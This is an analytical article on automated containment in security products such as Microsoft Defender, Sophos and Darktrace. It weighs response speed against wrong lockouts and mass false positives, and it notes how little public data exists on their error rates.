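In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on QNET, an international direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to download more malware. Defender then isolated the computer without help from an analyst.

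| Time | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | The employee opens the file, and the computer contacts the attacker's server | – |
| 09:23:20 | Malware runs, and two detection programs raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender chooses isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

Defender spent about 80% of the 128 seconds deciding what to do, so a faster isolation command would have saved little time. The hypothetical attack that doubles every 15 minutes would grow by about 10% in 128 seconds, far less than it would during a wait for approval.

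However, the count starts at the first high-severity alert, and the attack may have started almost an hour earlier. Microsoft writes that the computer was isolated before the malware could establish persistence, a way to survive a restart. But its timeline shows preparations for persistence before 09:22, so the isolated computer still needed a careful check.

This case shows that automated isolation can finish in about two minutes on a working company's network, but not how often that happens, because Microsoft chose the case. A vendor has little reason to publicise an isolation that took an hour or cut off the wrong computer. There is also no record of what the attack would have done if Defender had waited for an analyst. In September 2026, Microsoft described another success, in which Defender stopped an email fraud within four minutes of the first activity, and noted that response times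 vary. An operator would want to know the median response time, the times for the slowest 5% of cases, and the share of attacks in which Defender never acted.

### Turning containment against its owner

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper from the security training and research organisation SANS Institute, warns that attackers could use automatic containment to lock a company out of its own network. In the main test, Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts in a test network, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central login system (CSO Online, *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, 2026).

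The test was small and used a single configuration. It shows that this kind of lockout is possible, but not how likely it is in a large company or how often attackers try it. The result still matters because precision may not reflect the problem. The test network was under attack, so the detections that led to the lockout could all be counted as correct.

Enriquez also describes a real containment from spring 2025, after an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The containment worked, but the company's analysts didn't realise that Defender was responsible. They mistook the spreading restrictions for an attacker moving through the network and called in senior security staff for an emergency. A learned defender could cause the same confusion, so every containment should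 carry a clear label naming the program that ordered it and the reason.

A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online that the company had no comment on the paper but recommended keeping attack disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker. The spokesperson added that customers can adjust automation by device group, exclude particular accounts and devices, and reverse any action. Microsoft is probably right that turning the feature off would be a poor response for most companies, and exclusions would help if the company chose the right accounts in advance. But none of the controls Microsoft listed caps the total number of accounts that Defender can disable, and reversing an action requires somebody who can still log in. Enriquez recommends extra protection for privileged accounts and limits that apply to the whole system.

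Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that companies have to tune and test these features. Attackers could otherwise slow the response by getting administrators' accounts disabled.

### Mistakes that affected many customers at once

Independent reports of wrong containments mostly cover failures too large to go unnoticed. In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, had locked users out. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the service had flagged passwords as stolen, including some that people used nowhere else.

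According to *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* in Cybersecurity News, Microsoft said it had mistakenly recorded some users' login tokens, which keep people signed in. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which triggered false warnings of stolen credentials between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. Many administrators blamed a new program that Microsoft had introduced that weekend to revoke leaked credentials, and TechRadar found that Microsoft had given customers different explanations.

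One of those administrators described the lockout in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation is A Good Way to* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025). The new program appeared in the organisation's system at about 05:00 on Saturday 19 April, although the administrator hadn't installed it. The period in Microsoft's explanation began a day later, so the public record doesn't fully establish the cause. It also doesn't include the total number of people locked out.

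These lockouts show why a company can't treat every wrong containment as an independent event, although attack disruption didn't cause them. A precaution the vendor took produced false warnings for many customers at once. A system with excellent precision could lock out hundreds of employees in one morning, and its annual average would hardly change.

A year later, after an update on 30 April 2026, Defender's antivirus program identified legitimate certificates from the company DigiCert as malware (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Windows uses these certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. Defender automatically quarantined them on affected computers, which could cause browser warnings and stop legitimate software from working, according to the government notice *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert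 root certificates as malware*.

The incident is a useful test of whether an automated action can be undone, although quarantining a certificate isn't strictly containment because it doesn't directly restrict a host or account. Microsoft's corrected update also restored the missing certificates, so most customers didn't have to repair each computer by hand. Notebookcheck reported that some customers still saw the false alert after a later update, and that administrators who restrict updates had to check the repair themselves. As with CrowdStrike's failure, the cause was a data update, but these computers could still go online to receive the correction.

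### Other vendors and approval mode

The security company Sophos (2026) has published a year of results from a service that monitors 40,000 customers' networks. AI closed 52% of cases without human help. For cases the AI was allowed to resolve alone, Sophos reports an automated response 89 seconds after the case opened, but doesn't specify whether that is an average or a typical time. People handled cases that involved high stakes or unfamiliar attacks.

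These figures can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 128 seconds. Sophos starts counting when its system opens a case, which could be later than the first alert. The 52% also covers more than containment, so it doesn't show how many machines the AI isolated. Sophos's announcement didn't include a rate of wrong containments. In *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, Montenegro (2026) welcomed the data but called the false-positive rate of containment actions "the real test". Montenegro works for Futurum, a research firm that has done business with companies mentioned in the article.

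Huntress, another security company, advertises a false-positive rate below 1%, but that figure needs a definition. It could mean that under 1% of its reports are wrong, or that it wrongly reports under 1% of harmless events. In the second case, most of its reports could still be wrong, because harmless events far outnumber attacks.

The best-known public examples of approval mode come from Darktrace, which sells a system that can act automatically or wait for approval. *Stop the clock* describes a ransomware attack that continued while the system waited for approval that nobody gave. *Autonomous Response stops a runaway Trickbot intrusion* describes an intruder sending malware to about 280 devices while the system was also set to wait.

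These cases show the harm that waiting can do, but Darktrace has an interest in persuading customers to use automatic mode. A fair comparison would also count the times an analyst refused a wrong containment, which Darktrace has little reason to publicize. Darktrace says many customers start with human confirmation and switch to automatic mode within weeks. Comparing them with customers who did not switch would be misleading, because those who switched had probably seen few mistakes.

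Surveys suggest that most organisations remain cautious. In a Darktrace survey, 14% of security professionals said their AI could act independently, including by taking some remediation actions, while 70% required human approval. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* puts adoption of automated incident response, a broader category, at 39%. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats.

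Few of these organisations have a precise measure of how well their AI performs. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, which let respondents give more than one answer, 57% of AI users said a person reviewed every verdict before closing a case, and 40% said senior analysts checked a sample. Another 32% used labelled data or simulated attacks, and 19% relied on the vendor's accuracy figures. Darktrace, Prophet Security and Swimlane, whose guide summarises a SANS Institute survey, all sell security products. All three surveys recorded what people say they do, and none measured how often their systems make mistakes.

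### What the public record lacks

As of December 2026, no known public record for a deployed containment system gives how many containments were checked, how many were wrong, how long the wrong ones lasted, and how many attacks the system missed. Customers could collect some of this data themselves. Microsoft Defender logs each automatic containment and shows whether it is still active. But the share of containments that staff reverse isn't an error rate, because analysts also release correctly isolated machines after removing the malware. A company would have to record the reason for each release to count the errors.

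There is also no known public comparison of the same system with and without a particular safeguard, such as a cap on containments or a requirement for human approval. The nearest result is for TITAN, which is a source of evidence for the detectors rather than a safeguard. After Microsoft added TITAN, attack disruption stopped 21% more incidents and acted 1.9 times as fast, while precision stayed at 99%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

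A vendor could test a safeguard by switching it on for a random half of similar customers. Suppose 1% of containments are wrong and the safeguard halves that rate. If errors are independent, the vendor would need about 4,700 containments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft, which contains 81,000 accounts a month, would have enough in four days, although checking them would take longer. The invented company, with two isolations a day, would need almost 13 years.

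Approval would be harder to test with Defender's current settings, because attack disruption either acts without approval or doesn't act at all. Microsoft may already have the data to assess audit mode. It could publish how many detectors failed in audit mode, and how many healthy devices and accounts those detectors would have contained if released.
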